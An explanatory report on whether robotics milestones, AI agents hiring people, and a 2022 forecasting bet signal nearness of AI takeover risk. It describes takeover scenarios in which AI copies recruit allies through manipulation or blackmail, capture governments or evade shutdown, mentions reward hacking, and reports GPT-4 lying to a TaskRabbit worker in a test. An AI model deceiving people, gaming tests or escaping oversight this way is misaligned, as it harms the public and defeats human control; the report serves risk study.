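# Physical-world capability milestones as warnings of AI risk

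## Why physical ability might limit a dangerous AI

A physical-world capability milestone is a physical task that machines might learn to do, such as washing the dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen, assembling furniture or keeping a power station running. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence watch for such milestones because AI has advanced unevenly. Software now does much of the work people do at a desk, but it still changes the physical world mostly through people. If that dependence is what keeps a dangerous AI from causing the most harm, progress in robotics measures the danger better than progress in reasoning does. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder with a programme on advanced AI, takes roughly this view, saying that current systems, however capable, are "bottlenecked by their need for human hands".

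The danger starts with misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line. During training, the system tries things, and the process strengthens whatever habits produce high scores, which may not be the habits people want. An AI rewarded when a program passes its tests may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, and the score alone does not show which it learned. Misalignment does not require malice, and many cases are merely a nuisance.

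Misalignment becomes a catastrophe only if the system can act on its wrong goals at scale. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over the world that humans cannot reverse, with or without human extinction. The usual argument for why a misaligned AI might attempt this is that control helps with almost any goal, because it gives the system more resources and keeps it from being switched off. But an attempt makes sense only if it has a real chance of success, which depends on what the system can do. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the experts involved think AI could escape human control if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down, though opinions on the likelihood vary widely. None of those abilities involves a robot, so anyone who thinks physical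 ability is what holds AI back has to explain why a takeover would need robots.

### Harm, power and survival

An AI might need to act in the physical world to do harm, to gain and hold power, or to survive without people. Discussions often don't distinguish between these purposes, though a different kind of machine matters for each.

Causing harm requires the least physical ability. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab named Convergent Robotics, study what they call physical AI, meaning systems that act on the world directly, with some autonomy, through at least one actuator (a part that turns a signal into motion, such as a motor, a gripper or a valve). The term covers drones and driverless cars as well as robots, but not AI that works through human intermediaries. Their examples of harm include terrorist attacks with civilian drones, and an automated laboratory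 that makes and releases a hazardous compound, by accident or on purpose. Neither requires legs or dexterous hands. Coefficient Giving likewise thinks that a system able to carry out targeted attacks on world leaders, or to run a biology laboratory on its own, may pose a catastrophic risk even without a robot army. The limiting ability for harm could therefore be narrow, such as accurate flight or reliable handling of small volumes of liquid, and a machine might have it while still being unable to do everyday tasks like folding a towel.

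Power has always depended on large numbers of people following orders. As Alt and colleagues point out, a coup needs soldiers, and soldiers can refuse. Once machines do the soldiers' work, the number of people who have to agree falls from thousands to a few at the top. Their argument is mainly about human plotters, but the same check applies to an AI. Removing it would take enough machines that can work outdoors and over long distances against opposition, and fine dexterity would hardly matter. An AI might also gain power without any robots if enough people did what it asked.

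Of the things a dangerous AI might do, surviving without humans would require the most physical ability. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explained why in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. If AIs killed everyone today, they would stop running too, because nobody would be left to repair the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To outlast humanity, they would have to be what Cotra calls self-sufficient, able to keep running and multiplying if every human died. The limiting ability is breadth, because machines would have to do every essential job, including repairing other machines. A single essential job that only people could do might be enough to make the whole system fail.

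Coefficient Giving credits Cotra with the argument that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for "any durable AI takeover", but her claim in Planned Obsolescence is narrower. She ties self-sufficiency to human extinction, and finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while people still did key physical work for them. Coefficient Giving reasons that an AI which compromises the humans who maintain it undermines its own survival. That is a good reason for the AI not to kill them, but a much weaker reason to think it could not rule them, since governments stay in control while depending on farmers and power-station engineers every day.

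### The binding constraint

The limit that matters in any of these cases is the binding constraint, the only one whose removal would change what an AI can do. For example, if a bakery has flour for 500 loaves a day, enough bakers to shape 400, and one oven that can bake 100, the oven is the binding constraint. A second oven would double output, while more flour would not change it. With four ovens, the bakery could make 400 loaves a day. The bakers would then be the binding constraint, and a fifth oven would not increase output.

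If physical ability is the main limit on a misaligned AI, smarter models add little danger until better machines arrive, and progress in robotics is the warning sign to watch. If the AI lacks something else, such as the ability to evade oversight, a robot that can wash dishes hardly matters. The main limit may also be different for causing harm, gaining power and surviving, and it may change from year to year.

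Coefficient Giving cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation, the handling of physical objects, train on roughly 1% of the computing power that frontier models in other fields use. Computing power is therefore probably not the limit, and the models seem to lack data instead. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, are of little use today because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered driverless cars and delivery robots, thinks their bodies are inadequate as well, because the hands are crude, the batteries run down and the repairs cost too much.

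There is disagreement about whether software or hardware is the main limit on robots, and the answer affects how much warning people would get. If software is the main limit, an advance could quickly make existing robots useful, whereas if hardware is, there would be years of factory-building to observe. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype with human-like abilities and the first 100 million or billion affordable copies.

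### Moravec's paradox

The expectation that machines will reason well long before they handle objects well goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. The observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. For example, machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find hard to do in their heads, but could not match people at picking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s (Erdil, 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*). Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has shaped perception and movement for much longer than abstract thought, so these older skills feel simple to people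 despite their complexity.

Late 2026 seems to offer an extreme example of the paradox. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops proof-checking software, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports a library of checked mathematics, endorsed it the next day. Ten days later hundreds of mathematicians attended the Cambridge talk on which Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* is based.

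In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University knows of no robot that can be trusted with all of the laundry, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Yet at that year's World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Clothes are less predictable than a running track. A shirt may be inside out or twisted around a towel, and its shape changes as soon as a gripper lifts one corner. By August, start-ups had begun testing humanoid cleaners in homes, but the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected wider adoption to take years.

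Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the paradox is folklore. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it seems plausible because of the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Many tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and machines, and many others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. In his view, researchers have little interest in either kind, so the tasks they do discuss make it seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. He worries that the paradox gives people "false comfort" about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a problem that was hard for machines until around 2012, when deep learning sharply improved performance. Researchers had largely worked out the main ideas of deep learning before Moravec's book appeared.

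This seems right as a warning against using the paradox to forecast, but AI is still better at proving theorems than at doing laundry. Evolution may not be the best explanation for that difference. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, stresses that language models could learn from an enormous stock of existing books and web pages. Robots had nothing comparable. Narayanan suggests another cause, that AI improves fastest where it gets immediate and accurate feedback. A computer can check proofs repeatedly with little effort, whereas a robot that drops a shirt needs somebody to set up the next attempt.

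If robots lack only practice and data, the gap could close quickly once these are easy to get, and there are already hints of this. The roboticist Benjie Holson drew up a set of household tests for humanoids in September 2025, when he thought home robots were 15 years away. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says in its headline that "they beat it in months". Folding laundry in a test is still far from doing it every week in a crowded house. Even so, anyone who relies on robots' clumsiness for protection should keep checking what robots can do.

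### What an indicator has to do

A milestone is a stated capability or quantity, and observers can tell whether machines have reached it. It becomes an indicator when someone uses it as evidence of how near a danger is. A good indicator must meet three requirements.

A milestone has to be observable to serve as a warning, but the public mostly sees new robots in demonstration videos. Newman warns that such a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or may look smooth because it was edited. The Conversation recommends asking questions whose answers are harder to fake: whether the robot can deal with an unfamiliar object, whether it notices a mistake and recovers without help, and how long it can work before someone has to step in.

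A warning also has to come early enough. The time between reaching a milestone and the arrival of the danger it is meant to warn of is its lead time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues for monitoring on the grounds that early detection lets people intervene before a loss of control shows itself in safety failures or unauthorised behaviour. The lead time needed depends on the response. If a government needs two years to bring in rules for automated laboratories, a lead time of one year is too short.

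Finally, the milestone has to be more likely if the danger is near than if it is not. Tiangong Ultra's sprint probably fails this test, because engineers could build a very fast running robot even if AI takeover were decades away or impossible.

Some milestones fail as warnings because machines can reach them only once the danger is already present, or because the danger itself defines them. "Robots that could defeat every army on Earth" is a clear example.

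The seven proposed or possible milestones below are ordered roughly from familiar to remote. This order is not a forecast of which will come first. In the debate with Lee, for instance, Cotra called it plausible that some biologically inspired technology would make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots could.

1. AI gets physical work done through people instead of robots.
2. Machines wash dishes and drive cars, the subject of a bet from 2022.
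3. Robots handle objects they have never met before.
4. Language models control robots, an ability to set beside the risk thresholds of AI companies.
5. Capable robots exist in large fleets.
6. Automated laboratories run without people, or AI develops working microscopic machines.
7. An AI population no longer needs humans at all.

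## Acting through people instead of robots

The first milestone is an AI that can reliably get people to do physical work for it, whether by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them, or by winning a position from which it can give orders. How much the other six milestones matter depends partly on this one. If human labor is good enough, a misaligned AI doesn't have to wait for better robots, and robots' trouble with tasks like laundry doesn't protect anyone. A commenter on a 2022 bet about AI wrote that an AI might become dictator of every country on Earth while still being unable to wash dishes.

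### The argument that human hands are enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, worked through the argument in a 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes only a system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and deliberately leaves out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also supposes, for the sake of argument, that copies of the system cooperate to overthrow humanity.

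Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained it could then use that computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money through skilled work and use it to rent computers to run more copies.

People could still unplug the AIs at this point, so the AIs need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, property where they can run servers safely. To get one, they recruit human allies through manipulation, blackmail, or honest promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. The AIs give these allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. The authorities would find the danger hard to detect because the headquarters officially belongs to people. It then grows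 until it has factories, military equipment and enough supporters that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Robots appear late in this scenario, and people help to build them. That order is a problem for using robotics as a warning sign, because robots could still be clumsy when people lose the ability to shut the AIs down.

Karnofsky answers the objection that an AI has no body by arguing that Earth ought to worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. This comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of how much anyone can do with only the internet. Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, includes an exchange about a similar comparison, with the European conquest of North America. The reply there was that the Europeans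 weren't more intelligent but had brought cannons and muskets with them, and that without modern tools they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from a much more capable AI. In Karnofsky's summary, it has "cognitive superpowers". It can improve itself by doing its own research, hack into software across the world, manipulate people and generate vast wealth for itself or its human allies. It also plans well enough to avoid any attempt that people could detect and stop, and it invents weapons that are quick and cheap to build yet strong enough to overpower armies. Only the weapons require physical labour, and their design means that little is needed.

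Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence, consider it plausible that a superintelligent AI would need no robots, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". They write this in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people who picture an AI stuck in a box have failed to imagine it being even as resourceful as they would be in its place. They also expect companies to put AIs in charge of robot fleets anyway, so the later dangerous AI arrives, the more robots will already be in use.

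In other versions of the argument, AI systems need no secret recruits because people hand them power. Karnofsky describes companies spreading AI through the economy because it is profitable, until AI systems take part in high-level decisions and perhaps operate vehicles and military drones. The systems mostly behave well until they have a real chance of winning together, much as a population may live quietly under a government it later overthrows. For a fuller treatment, he refers readers to *What Failure Looks Like* by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano (2023) introduced his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* as "a little bit on the crazier end" and completely non-technical, though about things he believes.

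The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how an AI might also start by capturing a single government. In a dictatorship such as North Korea, the AI could become the ruler's secret adviser, and in a democracy it could work through an elected puppet. It would then have the country's nuclear weapons. Since nobody would welcome rule by an AI, it would stay hidden behind human officials while it built the robots it needed to go further. It would be most exposed to a foreign attack during this period.

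The process could be slower and less dramatic. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a path on which people transfer important decisions to AI, gradually lose the ability to make those decisions, and then lose any realistic way of taking them back. No step on that path requires a robot. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone isn't enough, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. They also say that each step needs its own evidence, and that impressive performance on an intellectual task is not evidence for the whole path.

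Even if an AI could take over without robots, robots might still make a takeover more likely. Bostrom and Christiano both argue that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could take over without general-purpose robots, but another forum post, *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, finds nothing in their discussions on how much a world already full of robots would add to the danger. Robots add little if the AI would probably win anyway, but they could add a great deal if its plans usually fail because a clerk or soldier refuses to cooperate.

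### Whether people would go along

The versions above need very different numbers of people. Yudkowsky and Soares's version needs a couple of assistants, Karnofsky's needs enough allies to run a headquarters, and the puppet government needs the staff of a state. The case against these versions is that those people might refuse, report what they see, or fail to agree among themselves.

Lee discusses the first two possibilities. When a reader pointed him to Karnofsky's argument, he replied that he wasn't convinced by the step where the AIs build an army. He imagines an AI that has a trillion dollars and can do the work of a million employees. He argues that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials will want to meet the chief executive and ask what the factory is for. Skilled workers will figure out that they are building killer robots,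 and some will tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would have to build ports and an airport before the first factory, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but Lee thinks a global war requires heavier equipment.

This is a strong reply to the scenario in which an AI tries to gain power by raising an army from nothing, but it is much weaker if the AI works through an existing army that already has its permits and soldiers who are used to following orders. Lee largely accepts this. He told another reader it was plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure, but doubts that people will have the discipline to do so.

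Whether an AI could cause harm through hired workers depends on what the workers know. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) points out that someone who takes a job through a site such as Fiverr or Upwork may have no idea that it is part of a crime. A courier, for example, sees an address and a parcel. Krook argues that such workers give an AI whatever abilities a human body has, including driving, carrying and smelling whether food has gone off, without any advance in robotics. One of Lee's readers made a similar point about Amazon's warehouses, where people pick and pack goods as a machine directs. The reader suggested that an AI controlling the machine could send anything anywhere without the packers noticing, and might then persuade the recipients by telephone to assemble and release small drones. Lee found this interesting but had trouble seeing how anyone could use consumer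 drones to rule the world. Both can be right, since a drone attack could do serious harm without coming close to a takeover.

Workers who don't know they are helping with a crime also have less legal reason to refuse. Accomplices normally risk prison, but these workers have no criminal intent, and the law doesn't treat an AI as capable of intent at all. Krook therefore proposes holding users and hired workers directly responsible in some cases. For risks that are common knowledge, this would include strict liability, which needs no proof of intent. Such liability would give a courier some reason to ask what is in a parcel.

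Coefficient Giving puts more weight on how many people an action requires. Today's physical routes to harm mostly depend on people, and the most dangerous actions need several of them to agree. An army of robots that could maintain itself and reach remote islands would need nobody's agreement. This explains well why robots would matter for gaining power, which involves many people. The puppet government is an attempt to avoid needing their agreement, because soldiers and officials who think they serve a human president don't have to agree to serve an AI. But the deception has to hold across the entire state, however odd the orders, until the robots are built.

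Fewer people can be enough to cause harm, as with the laboratory assistants, but someone skilled enough to handle dangerous organisms is much more likely than a courier to recognise what an instruction is for. Splitting the work among more people would hide its purpose better, but it would also create more chances for somebody to become suspicious, drop out or make a mistake. A superintelligent AI might find a way around this tradeoff, but an AI of roughly human ability would have the same trouble as human conspirators.

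*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a forum reply to Karnofsky, tentatively adds that his scenario, in which hundreds of millions of AIs working as researchers turn on their employer, seems to leave out geopolitics and most of the messiness of real events. Karnofsky answers a related objection, that rival AIs would keep each other in check, by saying that this balance fails if the AIs coordinate against people. Much of his argument depends on that coordination, and having people to act for them would not help the AIs achieve it.

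The last reply is that an AI which harms the people who maintain it harms itself. That stops an AI that can act physically only through people from outliving them, but not from ruling them. The sixth and seventh milestones cover how many people it would need to keep alive. The reply also doesn't rule out harm on a smaller scale. An AI could arrange the killing of a head of government or an outbreak in one city without losing its electricity supply. The reply also assumes that the AI weighs its own survival sensibly, which nobody can take for granted in a system whose goals went wrong in training.

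Businesses may build some of the organisation an AI would need for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages in the automation of physical production, the first of which is AI-directed human labour. Manual workers vary widely in output, and good enough instructions could make many of them more productive well before robots replace anyone. If Forethought is right, large numbers of people will become used to taking orders from software, and an instruction from an AI will no longer seem strange enough to report.

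### What AI agents have hired people to do

An early and often repeated example dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a group that later became METR tested whether the model could gather resources and avoid shutdown. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exercise showed that a model could produce a useful lie, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could organise people on its own, because researchers set up the exercise and helped GPT-4 carry out the steps.

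RentAHuman is an online marketplace that opened in February 2026. Its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, says that AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, "can now hire people in the real world". An agent can connect to the site directly, post a task, choose a worker and pay. By early December the site advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) observes that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so nobody wrote contract or labour law with AI employers in mind.

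The tasks are mostly small and often silly. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* lists requests to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and to play exhibition badminton for $100. Krook quotes an agent's request for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Another listing offered $90 for a robot shell design, with the explanation "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, think an AI probably wrote it.

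There is much less evidence of people doing this work than of advertisements for it. In one completed job, reported by Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*. He offered his labor for $5 an hour, but no agent approached him, so he applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, as well as an email.

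On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 listings offering 12,049 places for workers, few of which were filled. The median pay was $25. About a third of the listings, 99, came through channels meant for software. The busiest account using those channels posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation, but a person may still have written the program or approved its plans. Activity was highest in the first days after the launch, and the share of listings coming through software channels then fell to about a quarter.

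In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected a larger set of listings on 31 May and kept 779 that asked a person to do something. Of these, 48.5% asked for action in the physical world. Requesters had already cancelled more than half. Only 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the employer, and they came from 20 displayed names. Users and platforms assign those labels, so the true number could be higher or lower. Two rival sites were almost empty, and when YeckehZaare checked again in August, one had no open listings and the other had four.

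Hundreds of thousands of people offered to work for AI agents, but very few agents were hiring. A shortage of willing workers does not seem to be what keeps agents from acting through people. The agents may lack money of their own, useful plans, or owners who want physical tasks done.

Refusal looks weaker as a safeguard in this market than it does in Lee's factory. Workers had no reliable way to tell whom they were serving. Of the 303 listings in February, 300 described the employer as human, including every one that came through a software channel. Mehta and Deshkumar found requests that a careful person might have questioned, such as opening email accounts in bulk, impersonating someone in job interviews, and tracking down a named individual in San Francisco. In one automated scheme, workers phoned a public library and sent the answers straight to a computer. People were probably behind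 much of this, and the abuses are familiar from older job sites. Simple screening would have caught the cruder abuses. Seven rules, such as a search for requests to move the conversation to another app, flagged 52 listings with one false alarm.

### People who act for a chatbot without pay

Some users have acted because of a relationship with a chatbot, without being paid. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion he had created in the app Replika that he was an assassin whose purpose was to kill the Queen. According to Krook, the chatbot called this "very wise", and when he doubted that he could get in, it told him he could. On Christmas Day police arrested Chail with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where the Queen was staying. At his sentencing in 2023 the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

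However, the plan was Chail's own, and he was mentally ill. The chatbot agreed with him, as such programs tend to, and there is no sign that it was pursuing a goal his attack would have served. The case is evidence that software can contribute to harm by strengthening a dangerous intention, but the chatbot did not choose a task and find somebody to do it.

Coefficient Giving describes cases closer to the milestone, in which several people came to believe that an AI system was sentient, formed an emotional bond with it, and tried to carry out what they understood as its wishes. At least one case has led to a lawsuit alleging that an AI company was responsible for a death. Even in these cases, the wishes may have existed mainly in the user's interpretation of the conversation. Such followers are also hard to direct. They are few, often unwell, and likely to alarm their families, so they would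 be poorly suited to staffing a headquarters or a ministry. But one of Lee's readers pointed to Pizzagate and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January as proof that large numbers of people will act on false beliefs. Another replied that true believers mostly run such movements, and that much of the attraction is the company of other believers. It is unclear whether software could start such a movement from nothing.

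### What a threshold would look like

"AI can get people to do physical work" is too loose to serve as a milestone, because an AI agent has already done it. "Every army obeys an AI's orders" would come too late to serve as a warning, because the AI would already have taken over. A useful threshold lies between the two and has to specify at least three things.

Observers first need to know the size of the task. A delivery takes half an hour and needs no follow-up, whereas fitting out a laboratory or a server hall takes months and requires a plan that still works when parts arrive late or workers quit. The number of people also matters, but only if their tasks depend on one another. One listing in the February count offered 500 people $1 each to follow a social media account. Filling it would have been easier than getting ten people to build one machine. Finally, observers need to know whether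 the workers understood that they were serving an AI and what the result was for. If an AI can hire only people who know both, those people can still refuse the work.

In one concrete version, an AI might receive a fixed budget and a goal, with no person choosing the tasks or rescuing the plan. It would have to get 20 strangers to finish a week's work in which each depends on what another has done, such as building a few garden sheds, and succeed in eight attempts out of ten. In one set of trials, the workers would know that an AI employed them. In another, they would have agreed beforehand to take part in a study without being told who was in charge, and the experimenters would record how many guessed, asked questions or walked out. Success in the first set would mostly show that an AI can manage people. Success in the second, with few questions asked, would show that human refusal protects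 people less than Lee hopes, and it could come years before robots can build sheds well.

Existing measurements cover only part of this. Mehta and Deshkumar offer their count as a baseline for later studies, and YeckehZaare's categories can be used to track the share of listings that require physical action. Both counts describe what employers requested, but they don't show how much work people finished, how many of them worked together, or whether an AI had chosen the task. The marketplace handles the payments, so its records could probably show how much work was finished, and a regulator that wanted an early warning could start by asking for them.

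## Washing dishes and driving: a bet made in 2022

Most adults can wash dishes and drive without much thought, so it seems natural to expect machines to do both before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. In 2022, two forecasters made a bet with unusually precise terms about something close to that expectation.

The bet was a reply to an alarm. In April of that year, a writer on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. The post urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to act. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both later worked at Epoch AI, thought this strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to stake up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026, at even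 odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour. The events were:

1. AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects.
2. A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing time that would cost $1 billion to rent.
3. AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator.
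4. AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, on the first try.
5. AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
6. A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads them from an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet at close to human speed, without breaking any.
7. Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

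Two people accepted the offer. Tomás B. took the even odds, with $500 on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it. One reader objected that somebody could fully agree with the original alarm and still refuse the offer. The reader was right, because the 2030 bet made sense for Helm-Burger only if he put the chance of at least two events occurring above 75%, whereas the probability given in the alarm was little more than 30%, for a related but different prediction.

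### The terms for dishes and driving

The robot could use a dishwasher but had to load and unload it, with mistakes in fewer than 1% of full tests. Anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish in an ordinary setting counted as a mistake, even if the dish survived. The robot had to finish in less than 120% of the average human time, based on a published time study of the chore. The dishes had to start in natural positions so that nobody could program the exact movements beforehand. A video counted only if it included the failure rate and let viewers work out the time for at least ten dishes.

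These terms rule out almost every robot demonstration on the internet. To be 95% sure that the error rate was below 1%, an experimenter would need about 300 full tests in a row without a risky moment.

For driving, Tesla itself had to publish the error rate. The rate had to include mistakes that a human driver prevented by taking over, and cover the range of roads and weather that people normally drive in. The car had to be able, at least in theory, to drive between any two places in the United States that a car can legally reach. A mistake was major if, without a human stepping in, the car would have hit something, grossly broken a traffic law, failed to reach its destination or put somebody's life in serious danger.

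Barnett later decided that this bar was too low. He had wanted something like human performance and hadn't realised that most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. But one reader doubted that most people could drive that far without a risky blunder, and the definition supports that doubt. A person who drove around 13,000 miles a year and ran one red light every seven years would fail.

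### Whether a dangerous AI would have to do chores

Barnett defended the list by arguing that all seven tasks would be trivial for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, and very easy for a system a few steps short of it. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI were imminent while the world still lacked good self-driving cars, dishwashing robots, or AI that could solve mathematical word problems, because that would mean getting AGI "pretty much out of nowhere".

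The person who raised the original alarm, and had since retracted it, replied with one way this could happen. An AI might become extremely good at software engineering while its model of the physical world remained about as poor as AI models were in 2022. It could then improve itself rapidly, because that requires writing code. Driving and handling objects require an excellent understanding of video and solutions to control problems that "seem unrelated to symbolic intelligence". Another reader expected AI to solve word problems before any catastrophe, and thought self-driving cars and a dish-washing robot would probably come first too, but wasn't counting on them. The remark about an AI dictator who can't wash dishes, from the same discussion, goes further, since such an AI might never need to learn.

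Other readers doubted that the dish item measured AI at all. One imagined a machine, too big for a normal kitchen, that could put dishes away with almost no intelligence by using vibrating trays, an electromagnet for the cutlery and a lot of foam padding. The same reader added that AI might become easily good enough for the job without anyone building the robot, perhaps because a photograph of it holding a large knife would be bad publicity.

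### Why Barnett and Besiroglu conceded

In June 2022, within months of the bet, Google's language model Minerva solved more than half of the MATH problems. The previous best score was 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He also downloaded the problems, which he had known mostly from examples in blog posts, and found that many required little more than putting numbers into a formula. The 6.9% score had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model, so it had never been good evidence that the test was hard.

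By November Barnett thought he would probably lose. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with an average of 86.4% on MMLU, and readers began to tell him that he was about to lose or already had. One cited a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. He answered that the bet concerned the cost of one training run, not the cost of the computer, and that an average above 80% did not mean 80% on every subject. He was right on both points, and none of the seven events had clearly happened yet. But he still expected to lose and did not want years of people declaring victory early, so he conceded on 16 March. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

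In a retrospective, Barnett reviewed the seven items and called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for somebody who expected AI to take decades. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so 80% was less impressive than it looked. The computing power used for the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, a rate that would have passed the bet's limit before 2026. He had also missed DeepMind's finding that incorrect programs could pass the tests in APPS, and he thought he had relied on an exaggerated account of how hard an olympiad gold medal is. He was no longer sure what he had been thinking with the Tesla item. He still defended only the dish robot prediction, on which he suspected that he and Besiroglu "were fundamentally right".

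### Where the seven events stand

The concessions turned out to be justified. In May 2024 Google reported that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics scored 91.1% on MATH, choosing among many attempts at each problem and using no outside tools. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's olympiad. Two events were enough to lose the bet, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the even-odds version months before its deadline.

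The olympiad result is more secure than the MATH result because the olympiad problems were new. The bet excluded results from models that had seen test questions in training, and some readers suspected that models had seen MATH questions because scores fell when researchers changed the numbers in them. Another reader replied that the original numbers are often chosen to keep the working simple, so changing them may make the problems harder for people too. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on the 2026 olympiad problems, which leaves little room for doubt about the olympiad.

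AI has clearly passed the level that the APPS programming test and MMLU were meant to represent. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. The exact terms of the bet are harder to confirm, because developers now mostly report scores on newer tests than APPS and some of MMLU's official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, so an expert who answered every virology question correctly might still score below 80% on them.

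The giant training run is the only computer-based event in the bet that may not have happened. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 operations, which is a ten-thousandth of the bet's figure. A run costing $1 billion is harder to rule out, because companies rarely publish their training costs.

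#### Dishes

No robot is known to have met the terms for dishes. *Where Autonomy Works*, published by Rivière and Denain for Epoch AI in February 2026, rates robots on a range of tasks. It rates cleaning a whole kitchen as "Significant limits in lab", which means that robots have shown the separate skills but only under severe constraints. It rates the dishwasher part as approaching "Validated in lab", the next category up, which means that robots do most of a task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.

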